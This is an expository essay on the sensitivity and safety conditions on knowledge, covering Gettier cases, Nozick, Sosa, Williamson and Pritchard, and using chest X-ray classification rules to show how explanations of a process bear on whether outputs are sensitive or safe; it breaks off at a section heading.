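# Sensitivity and safety conditions on knowledge, and how explanations can provide evidence for them

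## Why a true and well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge

One of the oldest questions in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, is what a person needs besides a true belief in order to know something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and feels sure, for no particular reason, that it will land tails. He turns out to be right, but he did not know it would land tails. Requiring good grounds as well as truth rules out lucky guesses like this one, but a person can have good grounds for a true belief that are almost unconnected to what makes it true. Much of the epistemology of the last sixty years has been an attempt to say what is missing in such cases.

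Two proposed conditions on knowledge concern how things might have gone otherwise. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not hold it by the same method if it were false. A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false when formed by the same method. Both conditions depend on how the belief was formed, so an explanation of a person's reasoning, or of how a computer system works, can be evidence that a belief or an output meets them.

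### The stopped clock and Gettier's cases

In 1948 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clot that he thinks is going, and happens to look at the moment when it is right. The man gains a true belief about the time, but Russell writes that he "cannot be said to have knowledge" (quoted in OpenStax's textbook chapter *Knowledge*). When Russell came back to the clock in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), he used it just to show that only some true beliefs are knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge* point out that the original passage does not dwell on how well justified the man was.

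Sinhababu and Williams (2015), in *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety*, imagine someone who naps every afternoon between four and five and tells the time on waking by a clock that, as the sleeper knows, has always worked perfectly. Today the sleeper wakes at 4:30, sees the hands pointing to 4:30, and correctly believes that it is 4:30. But the clock stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier, when dust got into the mechanism. The sleeper has not been careless. People check only occasionally that their clocks are running, and those checks entitle them to trust a glance the rest of the time. The sleeper's belief is true and well supported, but the same glance a minute later would have produced a false belief.

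In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Edmund Gettier (1963) used this sort of accident to argue against the definition on which a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. His argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if someone is justified in believing one claim, correctly deduces another from it, and accepts the other on that basis, they are justified in believing the other too.

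Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, and he deduced it from a claim he had strong evidence for. But it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, not the ones he counted in Jones's. In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city Smith picked at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true by coincidence.

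Gettier concluded only that truth, belief and justification are not together enough for knowledge. He did not deny that knowledge requires each of them, and he offered no fourth condition. Philosophers now use "Gettier case" for any justified belief that is true by luck in this way, but such cases are older than the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot, and find water there under a rock.

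Gettier probably didn't overthrow a definition that had stood since Plato, though textbooks often say he did; the OpenStax chapter says the definition had lasted more than two thousand years. In *Justified True Belief*, Verhaegh (2025) examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the period thought that knowing and believing were different attitudes of mind, so that no improvement could turn a belief into knowledge. The search for a definition grew out of British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. Gettier's counterexamples still count against the definition, regardless of who held it.

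One early reply was that Smith and the sleeper each relied on something false. Smith assumed that Jones would get the job, and the sleeper assumed that the clock was running. So perhaps knowledge is justified true belief that does not rest on anything false. A case due to Carl Ginet challenges this proposal. Henry is driving through a county where someone has lined the road with barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance, he looks at the only real barn in the county and believes that it is a barn. He believes this because he sees the barn, and he does not seem to infer it from anything false. Most philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, although Ernest Sosa, who proposed the safety condition in 1999, later accepted that he does.

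Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that adding conditions one at a time will keep failing, and she gave a recipe for making counterexamples to any extra condition that a false belief could satisfy. The recipe starts with a justified false belief that satisfies the condition, then changes the story so that the belief comes out true by accident. The result is a justified true belief that meets the new condition but still seems to be true by luck. If she is right, more support of the same kind does not help, because a false belief could have had that support too. The recipe's first step fails for sensitivity and safety as philosophers usually understand them, because the actual situation is among the cases that count, so no false belief can meet either condition. It does not follow that either condition is correct, or that either is enough for knowledge.

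Not all luck prevents knowledge. Someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it is lucky to have learned what is in it, but has still learned it. In the stopped clock case, the sleeper lacks knowledge because, given how they checked the time, their belief was true only by luck.

### Possible worlds, counterfactuals and methods

Philosophers make this more exact using *possible worlds*. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and a *close* one differs little from how things are. The world in which the sleeper wakes at 4:31 is close, while the world in which a demon has deceived the sleeper since birth is presumably distant. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) treats closeness as a measure of distance and counts only the worlds within some small threshold of the actual one.

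There is no agreed way to measure that distance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* says that it depends, case by case, on the person, what they believe, the time and the method, and that we should not expect a sharp boundary. Even for a computer system, we cannot simply measure how much two inputs differ, as a pair of X-ray examples from Vandenburgh shows. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel of the film might have changed, yet that world is very close. If a hacker had doctored a healthy patient's film to match a sick patient's pixel for pixel, the two images would be identical, yet that world is distant because a great deal would have had to happen differently.

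We can also use closeness to interpret the *counterfactual conditional*, a statement of the form "if this were so, that would be so". On David Lewis's account, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer than any world with A but without C. It also holds, trivially, when A could not be true at all. "If it were 4:31, the sleeper would believe that it was 4:31" is true when the clock works, but false when the clock has stopped, because the sleeper would still believe that it was 4:30.

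A counterfactual conditional is not equivalent to its contrapositive, which swaps its two parts and negates both. In Lewis's example, Boris would have gone to a party if Olga had been absent. It may be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away. For the same reason, sensitivity ("if the belief were false, the person would not hold it") is not equivalent to safety, which Sosa first put roughly as "if the person were to hold the belief, it would be true". Sensitivity depends on what the person believes in the nearest world where the belief is false, however distant that world is, while safety depends on whether the person goes wrong in any of the close worlds.

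Both tests hold fixed the *method*, the way the person formed the belief. Suppose that at 4:31 the sleeper would have asked a neighbour for the time instead of looking at the clock. Then the sleeper would not have believed that it was 4:30, but this would not show that the clock was reliable. The tests should therefore consider only worlds in which the sleeper still goes by the clock. It is harder to decide how finely to describe a method. "Looking at the clock" and "going by the fact that the hands point to 4:30" are both fair descriptions of what the sleeper did, and Sinhababu and Williams use a clock that runs backwards to show that the choice between them can determine whether a belief counts as safe.

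### Reliability and the two X-ray rules

A method's *reliability* is the proportion of true results it gives over a stated range of cases. Alvin Goldman made this idea central to epistemology in 1979 by arguing that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. The range must be stated because the proportion depends on it. Someone who tells the time by clocks is right nearly always over a lifetime, but only for an instant twice a day if the range is limited to readings of a clock that stopped yesterday afternoon.

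Even a high, fixed probability of being right can leave out what matters in a particular case. Vandenburgh discusses an example from legal philosophy in which the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in a city and a court has to decide who caused a crash. Blaming Blue Bus every time would be right about four times in five, but none of the evidence is about the bus that crashed. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a rule that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time, even if no patient is examined.

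A less obvious version of this can occur in hospitals. Vandenburgh describes work by DeGrave and colleagues in which a model was trained to detect Covid from chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays came from different collections, and the model did very well in testing partly because it relied on differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders.

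Suppose that 500 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a certain disease. Rule A reports disease when the lungs look clouded. Rule B reports disease when the film carries a marker printed by one ward's machine. Each rule misses 10 cases and raises 10 false alarms, so each is right on 980 films. The disease causes the clouding but not the marker, which the machine prints on every film it takes. The marker is associated with the disease because an infection spread through the ward among patients who were there for other reasons.

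The rules are equally accurate. They could even go wrong on the same 20 films, and then no statistic computed from their outputs on this set could tell them apart. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the share of sick patients whom a test catches. On that measure both rules score 98%, so the medical word and the philosophical one should be kept well apart.)

But suppose a sick patient on the ward, whom both rules correctly classify as having the disease, had stayed healthy. The patient's lungs would have been clear, provided nothing else was clouding them, so rule A would not have classified the patient as sick. Rule B still would have, because the patient would still have been on the ward and the marker would still have been on the film. Similarly, if a healthy patient elsewhere in the hospital had fallen ill, rule B would still have classified that patient as healthy. Rule B's correct answers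 are therefore insensitive. Whether they are also unsafe depends on how easily a patient on the ward could have escaped the infection, and ten patients there did escape it.

We can see all this because the example states what each rule looks for, but nobody can state this for many modern systems. A system is *opaque* if people cannot explain its outputs even when they can inspect its calculations. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to make such a system a source of knowledge. An *explanation of the process* would provide the missing information by showing what an output or a belief depended on and how the system or person reached it. For example, "The film carried the marker, and the rule goes by the marker" explains why the rule reported the disease, while "The patient caught it from the next bed" explains only how the patient got it.

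### Beliefs, outputs, and beliefs that rest on outputs

Sensitivity and safety were first conditions on a person's beliefs, such as the opinion a radiologist forms after studying the lungs on a film. They also apply to a system's output if we replace "believes" with "reports", so we don't need to decide whether rule A believes anything. Its report of disease is sensitive if it would not have reported disease had the patient been healthy, and safe if the report could not easily have been false.

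These conditions are harder to apply to a doctor who believes the patient is ill because of a rule's output. For Vandenburgh, such a belief is safe if it is true in the similar worlds where the system gives the same result. That is a fair test of someone who simply accepts whatever the system reports, but real users often don't. A doctor already convinced by the patient's cough might accept a report of disease from rule A and dismiss a report of health. The doctor's belief would then not have changed with the facts, even though rule A's output would have. Another doctor might start from rule B's report, look at the lungs as well, and overrule the report whenever they are clear. Here the output is insensitive, but the belief may be sensitive because the doctor's method includes more than the rule.

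## Sensitivity, or whether the belief would change if the facts did

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the sensitivity condition its best-known form in his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*. As Nozick argues in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridged version of the relevant chapter, a true belief counts as knowledge if it meets two further conditions. If *p* is what the person believes, these are:

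- **Sensitivity:** if p were false, the person would not believe p.
- **Adherence:** if p were true, the person would believe p.

Nozick said that a belief meeting both conditions "tracks" the truth.

Sensitivity gives the expected answer in Gettier's cases. In Nozick's version of the Ford example, he has strong evidence that one of two visitors to his office owns a Ford. That visitor doesn't, but the other, a stranger, does, so Nozick's belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true. But if nobody there had owned one, he would still have believed somebody did, because his evidence was about the wrong person. Sensitivity also explains why the fake barns in Henry's case matter only when they are nearby. In the county full of barn fronts, if Henry had not been looking at a real barn, he might well have been looking at a fake and taken it for a barn. If all the fakes were in another country,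 he would probably have been looking at a house or an empty field and would not have believed it was a barn.

Nozick added adherence to rule out some true, sensitive beliefs that aren't knowledge. In one case, a man is floating in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain to give him whatever beliefs they like, and they happen to give him the belief that he is floating in a tank. His true belief is sensitive, because if he weren't in the tank, nobody would be giving it to him. But he doesn't know where he is, since the scientists could just as well have made him believe he was somewhere else. In another case, which Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report that a dictator is dead, and then every outlet in the country falsely denies it. One reader misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. If she had seen them, she would have stopped believing it like everyone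 else, so on Nozick's account she doesn't know that the dictator is dead.

On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, adherence would add nothing to true belief. When someone has a true belief that p, p is true and they believe it in the actual world, and no world is closer to the actual world than itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick rejected this part of Lewis's account. He took adherence to mean that the person also believes p in the other close worlds where p is true.

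### The grandmother and her method

A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her that he was well, to spare her distress. She would have believed he was well even if he wasn't, so her belief is insensitive. But she surely knows that he is well, because she is looking straight at him.

Nozick's solution was to hold fixed the method she used to form the belief. Baumann, in *Nozick's defense of closure*, states the revised condition roughly as follows: if p were false and the person used method M to settle whether p, they would not believe p on the basis of M. The grandmother's method is to look at her grandson. If she had looked at him when he was ill, she would have seen that he was, so her belief is sensitive after all. What the family would have told her doesn't matter, because believing them would have been a different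 method.

Fred Dretske had published a similar idea ten years earlier. His 1971 paper "Conclusive Reasons" proposed that someone knows p on the basis of a reason only if they would not have had that reason unless p were true. The grandmother's reason is that her grandson looks well, and he would not have looked well if he had been ill. Friends who had read Nozick's draft told him about Dretske's work, and he credited it in a note. Dretske's condition is about the person's evidence while Nozick's is about their belief, but Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* treats the two accounts as one view because they agree about the main cases.

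### Sensitivity as a probability

Applying Nozick's condition requires deciding which world where p is false is closest, and similarity can be a poor guide. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, imagines a tiny cosmic ray that vaporises a tree and then looks to you exactly like the tree. That world is physically more like ours than one in which landscapers have cut the tree down and hauled it away. But the possibility of such a ray does not seem to threaten your knowledge that there is a tree in front of you. Roush thinks this is because such a ray is so improbable.

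She therefore replaces the counterfactuals with conditional probabilities:

- **Sensitivity:** P(the person does not believe p | p is false) > s
- **Adherence:** P(the person believes p | p is true) > t

The vertical bar means "given that". The thresholds s and t depend on how bad each kind of error would be for whoever is judging whether the person knows. Roush set both at 0.95 in her earlier book, *Tracking Truth* (see the review by Arló-Costa, 2006). Every way p could be false now counts in proportion to its probability.

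Suppose that 100 of 5,000 patients have a disease. A test gives a positive result for 98 of the 100 sick patients, and also for 98 of the 4,900 healthy ones. One doctor always believes the test. Consider this doctor's beliefs that particular patients are healthy:

- Sensitivity: the doctor avoids this belief for 98 of the 100 patients of whom it is false, which is 0.98.
- Adherence: the doctor holds it for 4,802 of the 4,900 patients of whom it is true, which is also 0.98.

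Another doctor skips the test and believes every patient is healthy. Both doctors are right about 4,900 of the 5,000 patients. But the doctor who skips the test would believe a patient was healthy no matter how sick they were, so this doctor's sensitivity figure is 0.

*Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* (Roush 2020) similarly compares two factory inspectors to help explain why courts distrust purely statistical evidence. One widget in a thousand is defective. One inspector approves everything, and the other uses a detector that errs once in a thousand times, so they are equally accurate overall. But if a batch of 10,000 happens to contain 5,000 defective widgets, the inspector who approves everything will make 5,000 mistakes and the one with the detector about ten.

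A high sensitivity figure does not mean that the belief is probably true. Take the first doctor's beliefs that particular patients are *sick*. Sensitivity and adherence are again both 0.98, but 196 patients test positive and only 98 of them have the disease. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.98/0.02, or 49, but the odds were only 1 to 49 to begin with. Roush accepts that strong evidence can leave a hypothesis improbable in this way, and she says that a right to believe it plausibly requires a high probability too. (For the belief that a patient is sick, philosophical sensitivity corresponds to what doctors call a test's specificity, and adherence corresponds to what they call its sensitivity.)

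Arló-Costa objects that conditional probabilities obey different logical laws from counterfactuals, so using them changes the subject. The X-ray rule that goes by a ward's marker shows how the two can give different verdicts. The rule wrongly reported disease in only 10 of 500 healthy patients, so the probability that it does not report disease, given that the patient is healthy, is 0.98. The rule that looks for clouded lungs does no better. But those 10 were the only healthy patients on the ward, so among patients there the probability is 0. This matches the counterfactual verdict, but we get it only by holding fixed that the patient was on the ward, which the formula itself does not require.

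### Knowing something without knowing what follows from it

Most philosophers think that if you know one thing, and believe another because you deduced it from the first, then you know the second too. This principle, called *closure*, conflicts with sensitivity.

Nozick's example was his own belief that he was awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem. This belief was sensitive because, if it had been false, he would have been standing up, asleep or in a neighbouring town, and would not have held it. His belief implied that he was not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while someone stimulated his brain to make him think he was in Jerusalem. But if he had been in the tank, he would still have believed that he was not. On his account, he knew that he was in Jerusalem but not that he was outside the tank. Dretske's example was a visitor to a zoo who sees a zebra and knows that it is one.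 The visitor has done nothing to rule out a cleverly disguised mule, and would still have believed the animal was a zebra if the zoo had put such a mule there.

Nozick thought this was a strength of his account, because it let him agree with the sceptic that we cannot know we are not in a tank and still hold that we know where we are sitting. He also argued that closure must fail for any account of this kind. Deduction preserves truth, so a condition that deduction always preserves will probably concern only what happens when the propositions are true. But knowledge also depends on what the person would believe if the proposition were false. The sceptic uses this dependence to show that we don't know we are outside the tank, but then assumes closure, which is incompatible with it.

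Closure failure is harder to accept in an example from Saul Kripke. Suppose that in Henry's county some of the real barns are red but none of the fakes are. Henry sees a red barn. If it had not been a red barn, it would not have looked like one, so his belief that it is a red barn is sensitive. But if it had not been a barn at all, it might well have been a white fake, and he would have taken that for a barn. His belief that it is a barn is therefore insensitive, so he would know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

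Defenders of sensitivity reply that Henry *inferred* that it was a barn from its being a red barn. He could not have made that inference from a white fake, so he would not have formed the belief by the same method. This makes both of his beliefs sensitive and saves closure. But Alspector-Kelly points out that, in a county full of fakes, Henry does not seem to know that he is looking at a barn, and the colour of the real ones should not change that when he knows nothing about it. The reply implies that Henry knows both that it is a barn and that it is a red barn, when he seems to know neither. Baumann worries more generally that we have no principled way to choose between "inferring it from a red barn" and "going by how the building looks" as the description of Henry's method. Nozick's defenders and critics can therefore each choose the description that gives the answer they want about whether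 Henry knows.

People who deny closure also have to let someone say, "I know that I have hands, but for all I know I am a handless brain in a vat." Alspector-Kelly argues that this sounds absurd mainly because the speaker is talking about themselves. Suppose he and his wife read on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While she is getting coffee, an agent tells him that the timetable hasn't changed. He can naturally say that his wife knows when the train leaves, even though she doesn't know that the timetable is still correct.

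This reply leaves a more technical problem unsolved. Nozick accepted that a person who knows p can come to know "p or q" by deduction, and that knowledge carries over between logically equivalent claims. From "I have hands", one can come to know "I have hands or I am not a handless brain in a vat". Since nobody with hands is a handless brain in a vat, this disjunction is equivalent to "I am not a handless brain in a vat", which Nozick said we cannot know. Alspector-Kelly concludes that the account is inconsistent as Nozick wrote it.

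Roush avoids the conflict by not making sensitivity necessary for knowledge. On her 2005 definition, people know the truths they track, and also the truths they believe because these follow from other things they know. Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, objects that combining tracking with closure makes knowledge too easy to get. Suppose a card player can see exactly which five cards she holds. She also believes that there are more flies than pandas, but only because she wrongly thinks pandas are extinct. If she believes the conjunction of these two claims, the easiest way for it to be false would be for her to hold different cards, and then she would not believe it. So she tracks the conjunction, and by closure she knows that there are more flies than pandas. Weatherson gives a similar argument against the probabilistic version: any particular hand is so improbable that if such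 a conjunction is false, the cards are almost certainly the reason. Roush has since changed the definition, and she argues that the new one no longer makes knowledge too easy to get.

Closure matters for science as well as for scepticism, because scientists often rely on results they have deduced from what they already know. In *Closure Failure and Scientific Inquiry*, Roush (2017) argues that scientists should not have blanket trust in such results unless we have a principled way to tell where closure fails.

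### Truths that could not have been false

There is no possible world in which 7 + 5 is not 12, so on Lewis's account any belief that 7 + 5 is 12 is trivially sensitive. If someone flipped a coin to decide whether to believe a theorem and came to believe it, that belief would be sensitive too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick admitted that sensitivity could not be a condition on knowledge of necessary truths. The adherence condition still rules out the coin flipper's belief as knowledge, because they could easily have ended up not believing the theorem.

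Roush proposes that we look instead at how a person's beliefs depend on each other. To know that q implies p, someone must be likely to believe p given that they believe q, and likely not to believe q given that they don't believe p. Tony Brueckner objected that a person could meet these conditions just by firmly believing an implication they had read in a tabloid headline. Roush answers that someone can believe the headline stubbornly without adjusting their other beliefs to fit it. She does not require a person to be able to prove the implication, because most people know simple logical truths they could not prove. On her view, a mathematician may need a proof to come to know a theorem, but having the proof is not part of knowing it. Her account keeps Nozick's idea that knowledge is responsive to how things are, but replaces his test.

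### The rubbish chute and the short-sighted grandmother

In Ernest Sosa's counterexample, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building, and a few moments later he believes that it is in the basement. The chute has never failed, and Ernie knows that it is well maintained. If the bag had snagged, he would still have believed that it was in the basement, so his belief seems insensitive. But if that means he doesn't know where the bag is, people know very little about anything they have not observed. Jonathan Vogel made the same point with the example of someone who leaves ice cubes outside for four hours on a hot day and surely knows that they have melted.

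Kelly Becker and Roush reply that Ernie knows only that the bag is *very likely* in the basement. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, finds this implausible because we take ourselves to know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not merely that it probably will. Other philosophers reply that a chute this reliable would hardly ever snag a bag, so if the bag were not in the basement, it would more likely be because Ernie was busy and never dropped it, or because the chute was closed for maintenance. In either case, he would not have believed that the bag was in the basement.

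Zhao argues that this second reply works only on one of two ways of adding the method to Nozick's condition:

- **Same-method version:** if p were false and the person used method M, they would not believe p.
- **Closest-world version:** if p were false, the person would not believe p by method M.

Ernie's method includes seeing the bag go into the chute. The same-method version therefore excludes the worlds in which he never drops the bag, leaving those in which it snags. He forms a false belief when the bag snags, so his actual belief is insensitive. The closest-world version includes the worlds in which he never drops the bag. He doesn't use the method in those worlds, so he doesn't form a false belief by it, and his actual belief is sensitive.

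But a different grandmother's case is a problem for the closest-world version. Her eyesight is so bad that she could mistake a sick grandson for a healthy one, and as before, her family would lie to her if he were ill. In the closest world where he is ill, she relies on her family and not on her eyes, so the closest-world version counts her actual belief as sensitive. This seems wrong, because she was lucky to be right. The same-method version correctly counts her belief as insensitive, because if she had looked at her grandson when he was ill, she would still have thought he was well.

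Zhao concludes that neither version handles both cases. Baumann had suggested that the right place to mention the method might vary by case, but Zhao thinks that choosing a version for each case would make sensitivity's successes ad hoc. A defender could also say that sensitivity is only one requirement among several, and that another excludes the short-sighted grandmother. Zhao replies that philosophers wanted sensitivity precisely to exclude lucky beliefs like hers.

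The argument assumes that Ernie knows where the bag is. Most philosophers deny that someone can know from the odds alone that their lottery ticket will lose. Anyone who likewise denies that Ernie knows can keep the same-method version, but will have to deny that we know many everyday things. The stopped clock case also supports the same-method version, because the closest-world version would count the sleeper's belief as sensitive if the sleeper would have asked a neighbour at any other time.

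### Checking whether something is so

Many epistemologists reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, and they also dispute whether people could ever know that their own beliefs are sensitive. Only four of the thirteen essays in the 2012 collection *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* defend the condition, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In *Knowing and Checking*, Melchior argues that sensitivity is necessary for *checking* whether something is so, but plausibly not for knowing it. A person cannot check whether p by a method that would have indicated p even if p were false.

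This fits many of the difficult cases. Ernie may know that the bag is in the basement, but he can't check by thinking about the chute's good record. He would have to go downstairs and look. The zoo visitor can check whether the animal is a zebra or a rhino by looking, but not whether it is a disguised mule. The doctor who believes every patient is healthy is right 98% of the time but has not checked anyone.

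Melchior uses the difference between knowing and checking to explain the puzzles about closure and scepticism. While we are checking something, we tend to think that we don't yet know it, even if we knew it before we began. *Checking and Inquiry* aims to explain why we have this tendency, if knowledge does not require checking, through the connection between checking and inquiry.

Necessary truths also cause trouble for this proposal, because people do check sums and proofs. Melchior deals with them by bringing in impossible worlds, in which a sum could come out differently. *A Note on Knowing and Checking* proposes instead that a way of checking a necessary truth is bad if it could easily have led to a false belief. For example, a calculator stuck on 12 gives the right answer to 7 + 5 but would have given the wrong one to 7 + 6.

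## Safety, or whether the belief could easily have been false

Sosa proposed safety as a replacement for sensitivity, and his 1999 version reverses Nozick's conditional: if the person were to believe p, p would be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sosa followed Nozick in rejecting the part of Lewis's account that would make this conditional hold automatically for every true belief. Sosa's conditional requires p to be true in *all* the close worlds in which the person believes p by the same method. The sleeper's belief about the time is not safe, because the clock had stopped.

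In Timothy Williamson's version of the safety condition, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), someone who knows something "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". He does not offer this as part of a definition of knowledge. He thinks we decide whether another case is similar enough partly by deciding whether the person knows, so we cannot work out who knows what from safety alone. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, a report of John Hawthorne's views on Williamson's theory, points out that this makes the theory hard to refute with a counterexample. It also makes the theory less useful for finding out whether a particular belief is knowledge.

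Duncan Pritchard arrived at safety by analysing luck. He counts an event as lucky if it happens in the actual world but fails to happen in many of the close worlds that start from the same conditions. Someone whom a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone missed by a metre, because the world in which the first person dies is closer. Pritchard therefore gives the closest worlds more weight. He considers the nearby worlds in which the person forms the belief in the same way, and counts the belief as safe if it is true in all of the very close ones and most of the others. Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close world.

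On all three versions, someone can safely believe something they might easily not have believed. If you see a car coming, your belief that it is coming can be safe even if you nearly looked at a squirrel instead.

### How safety and sensitivity come apart

Your belief that you are not a brain in a vat is insensitive, like Nozick's belief that he was not in the tank. But if nothing like that could easily have happened, your belief is true in every close world, and so safe. This lets defenders of safety say that you know you have hands and also know that you are not a handless brain in a vat, without giving up closure. Safety also allows Ernie to know that his rubbish bag is in the basement, if the chute is good enough that the bag could not easily have snagged.

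This reply to the sceptic assumes that the vat worlds are distant. Pritchard also replies that a brain in a vat would not be using your method. You see your hands, while the brain receives images of hands, so its mistakes don't make your belief unsafe even if the vat worlds are close. Both replies explain how you could know that you are not in a vat if you are lucky enough to live in an ordinary world, but neither lets you prove it to a sceptic.

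A belief can also be sensitive but unsafe. In a case from Alvin Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to give the correct reading of 38°C. In the closest world in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in another close world nobody distracts her and she believes a wrong reading, so her actual belief is unsafe. The safety condition handles this case better, since whether Mary can learn her temperature from a bad thermometer should not depend on an interruption that never happened.

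### What to hold fixed

Suppose you look at a pencil on a desk and then walk slowly backwards until it is a blur. If looking at the pencil counts as the same method at every distance, your belief at the start is unsafe, because you could easily have used that method from further away and formed a false belief. Williamson avoids this by dividing methods very finely. He counts seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different bases for belief, and he allows two methods to differ even when the believer could not tell them apart. For example, inferring that someone is married from their ring is a different method when they reliably wear the ring than when they don't.

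Nozick counted two methods as different only if the person using them could notice the difference. Pritchard objects that people are often wrong about how they formed a belief. If someone thinks they recognised a face but actually went by the name badge, whether they could have gone wrong depends on the badge. But if methods can depend on things the person doesn't notice, we need some limit on which of those things count as part of the method. Epistemologists call the problem of setting this limit the *generality problem*. Reliability theories face it too, and Williamson accepts that it arises for safety.

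Which worlds count as close also depends on the time. Someone who read in May 2009 that London would host the 2012 Olympics could know it, even though the British economy later collapsed and the games never took place in some worlds that were just like ours in 2009. Yet two worlds can be close without sharing their whole past. Suppose Sally sees red shoes under red lights in a showroom. If the owner might easily have put out white shoes that morning, Sally doesn't know that the shoes are red, even though the red shoes are already on the shelf when she arrives.

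### Sums, calculators and other propositions

Pritchard describes a man called Mathema who works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that produces numbers at random. It shows 156, which is right. Since 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, Mathema's belief could not have been false, so it is safe on Sosa's version.

Pritchard and Williamson both deal with this by also considering other propositions. Mathema could easily have believed that 12 × 13 was 157, which is false. On Pritchard's later version, a belief is safe only if any belief the person might easily have formed on the same basis would have been true. Williamson also counts similar propositions that the person might have believed on a similar basis.

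We need to limit which beliefs count toward safety. Grundmann (2020) points out in *Saving safety from counterexamples* that if every belief based on your current vision counted, you could not know that there was a cup on the table when someone could easily have put a fake spoon next to it.

In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao argues that no way of setting the limit gives the right answer in both of the following cases. The first comes from José Zalabardo. Roger's friend Novak, who works for the British intelligence service MI6, tells him that MI6 does not keep a secret collection of brains in vats, and Roger believes him. Novak wrongly thinks that MI6 does keep one and is trying to hide this from Roger, so his lie happens to be true. Roger seems to be right by luck, but he could not easily have been wrong, because nobody has the technology to keep such brains. Novak is reliable about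 everything else, so anything he told Roger on another subject would have been true as well.

Roger could easily have formed one false belief, about what Novak believed. If Roger had asked whether Novak himself believed that MI6 had no such brains, Novak would have said yes. So a defender of safety can call Roger's belief unsafe by treating propositions about what the speaker believes as relevant to safety.

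The second case adapts one from Jennifer Lackey. Stella, a creationist, teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, but she has prepared the lesson carefully from reliable sources, and most philosophers agree that her pupils come to know it. Her school also requires her to say that she believes what she teaches, so her pupils could easily have formed a false belief about what she believes. If beliefs of this kind make Roger's belief unsafe, they should make the pupils' belief about human evolution unsafe too, and if they don't count, Roger's belief is safe.

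Zhao considers the reply that Stella speaks for an institution, and answers that we could easily change the story so that Novak does too. A more promising difference is that Stella's sources make her statement reliable, while Novak's statement was true only because he was mistaken. But this difference concerns how each statement came to be true, and we can't capture it just by deciding which other propositions are close.

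### Lottery tickets

Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery. The draw has taken place, but you haven't seen the result. You believe your ticket lost, and it did. Your belief had a probability of 0.999999, yet most philosophers say you didn't know your ticket had lost. If you then read the result in a newspaper, you do know, even though newspapers probably misprint results more often than once in a million times.

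Pritchard explains this by separating closeness from probability. Your ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, so that world is close, but the newspaper would be wrong only if something had gone wrong in its editing and checking. A critic could reply that a single typesetting slip is a smaller change than seven balls landing differently. If so, safety would imply that we can't learn lottery results from newspapers.

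Williamson also denies that being safe means having a low risk of error. He argues that, as we ordinarily talk about danger, if you are safe from being shot by each person who might shoot you, then you are safe from being shot. This would not follow if "safe" meant "at low risk", because low risks add up. If each of a hundred snipers independently had a 1% chance of hitting you, your chance of being hit would be about 63%. Williamson therefore takes safety to mean that the bad outcome happens in no close world. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), he accepts the consequence that people can know things that were objectively very unlikely to be true.

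Lotteries also raise a problem for ordinary knowledge about the future. Suzy seems to know that she won't be able to afford a house this year. If she has a lottery ticket, her not being able to afford a house implies that the ticket won't win a large prize, so by closure she could know that too. Pritchard replies that as long as Suzy has the ticket, she knows neither. Williamson still denies that she could know from the odds that the ticket will lose, but he is willing to say that she could know it by deducing it from other things she knows about her future. On his view, two people whose tickets have the same odds could differ in whether they know that their ticket will lose. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (Zhao and Baumann 2020) argues that Pritchard's solution fails and that the problem threatens every current version of safety that relies on close possibilities.

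### Fake barns and the probability of error

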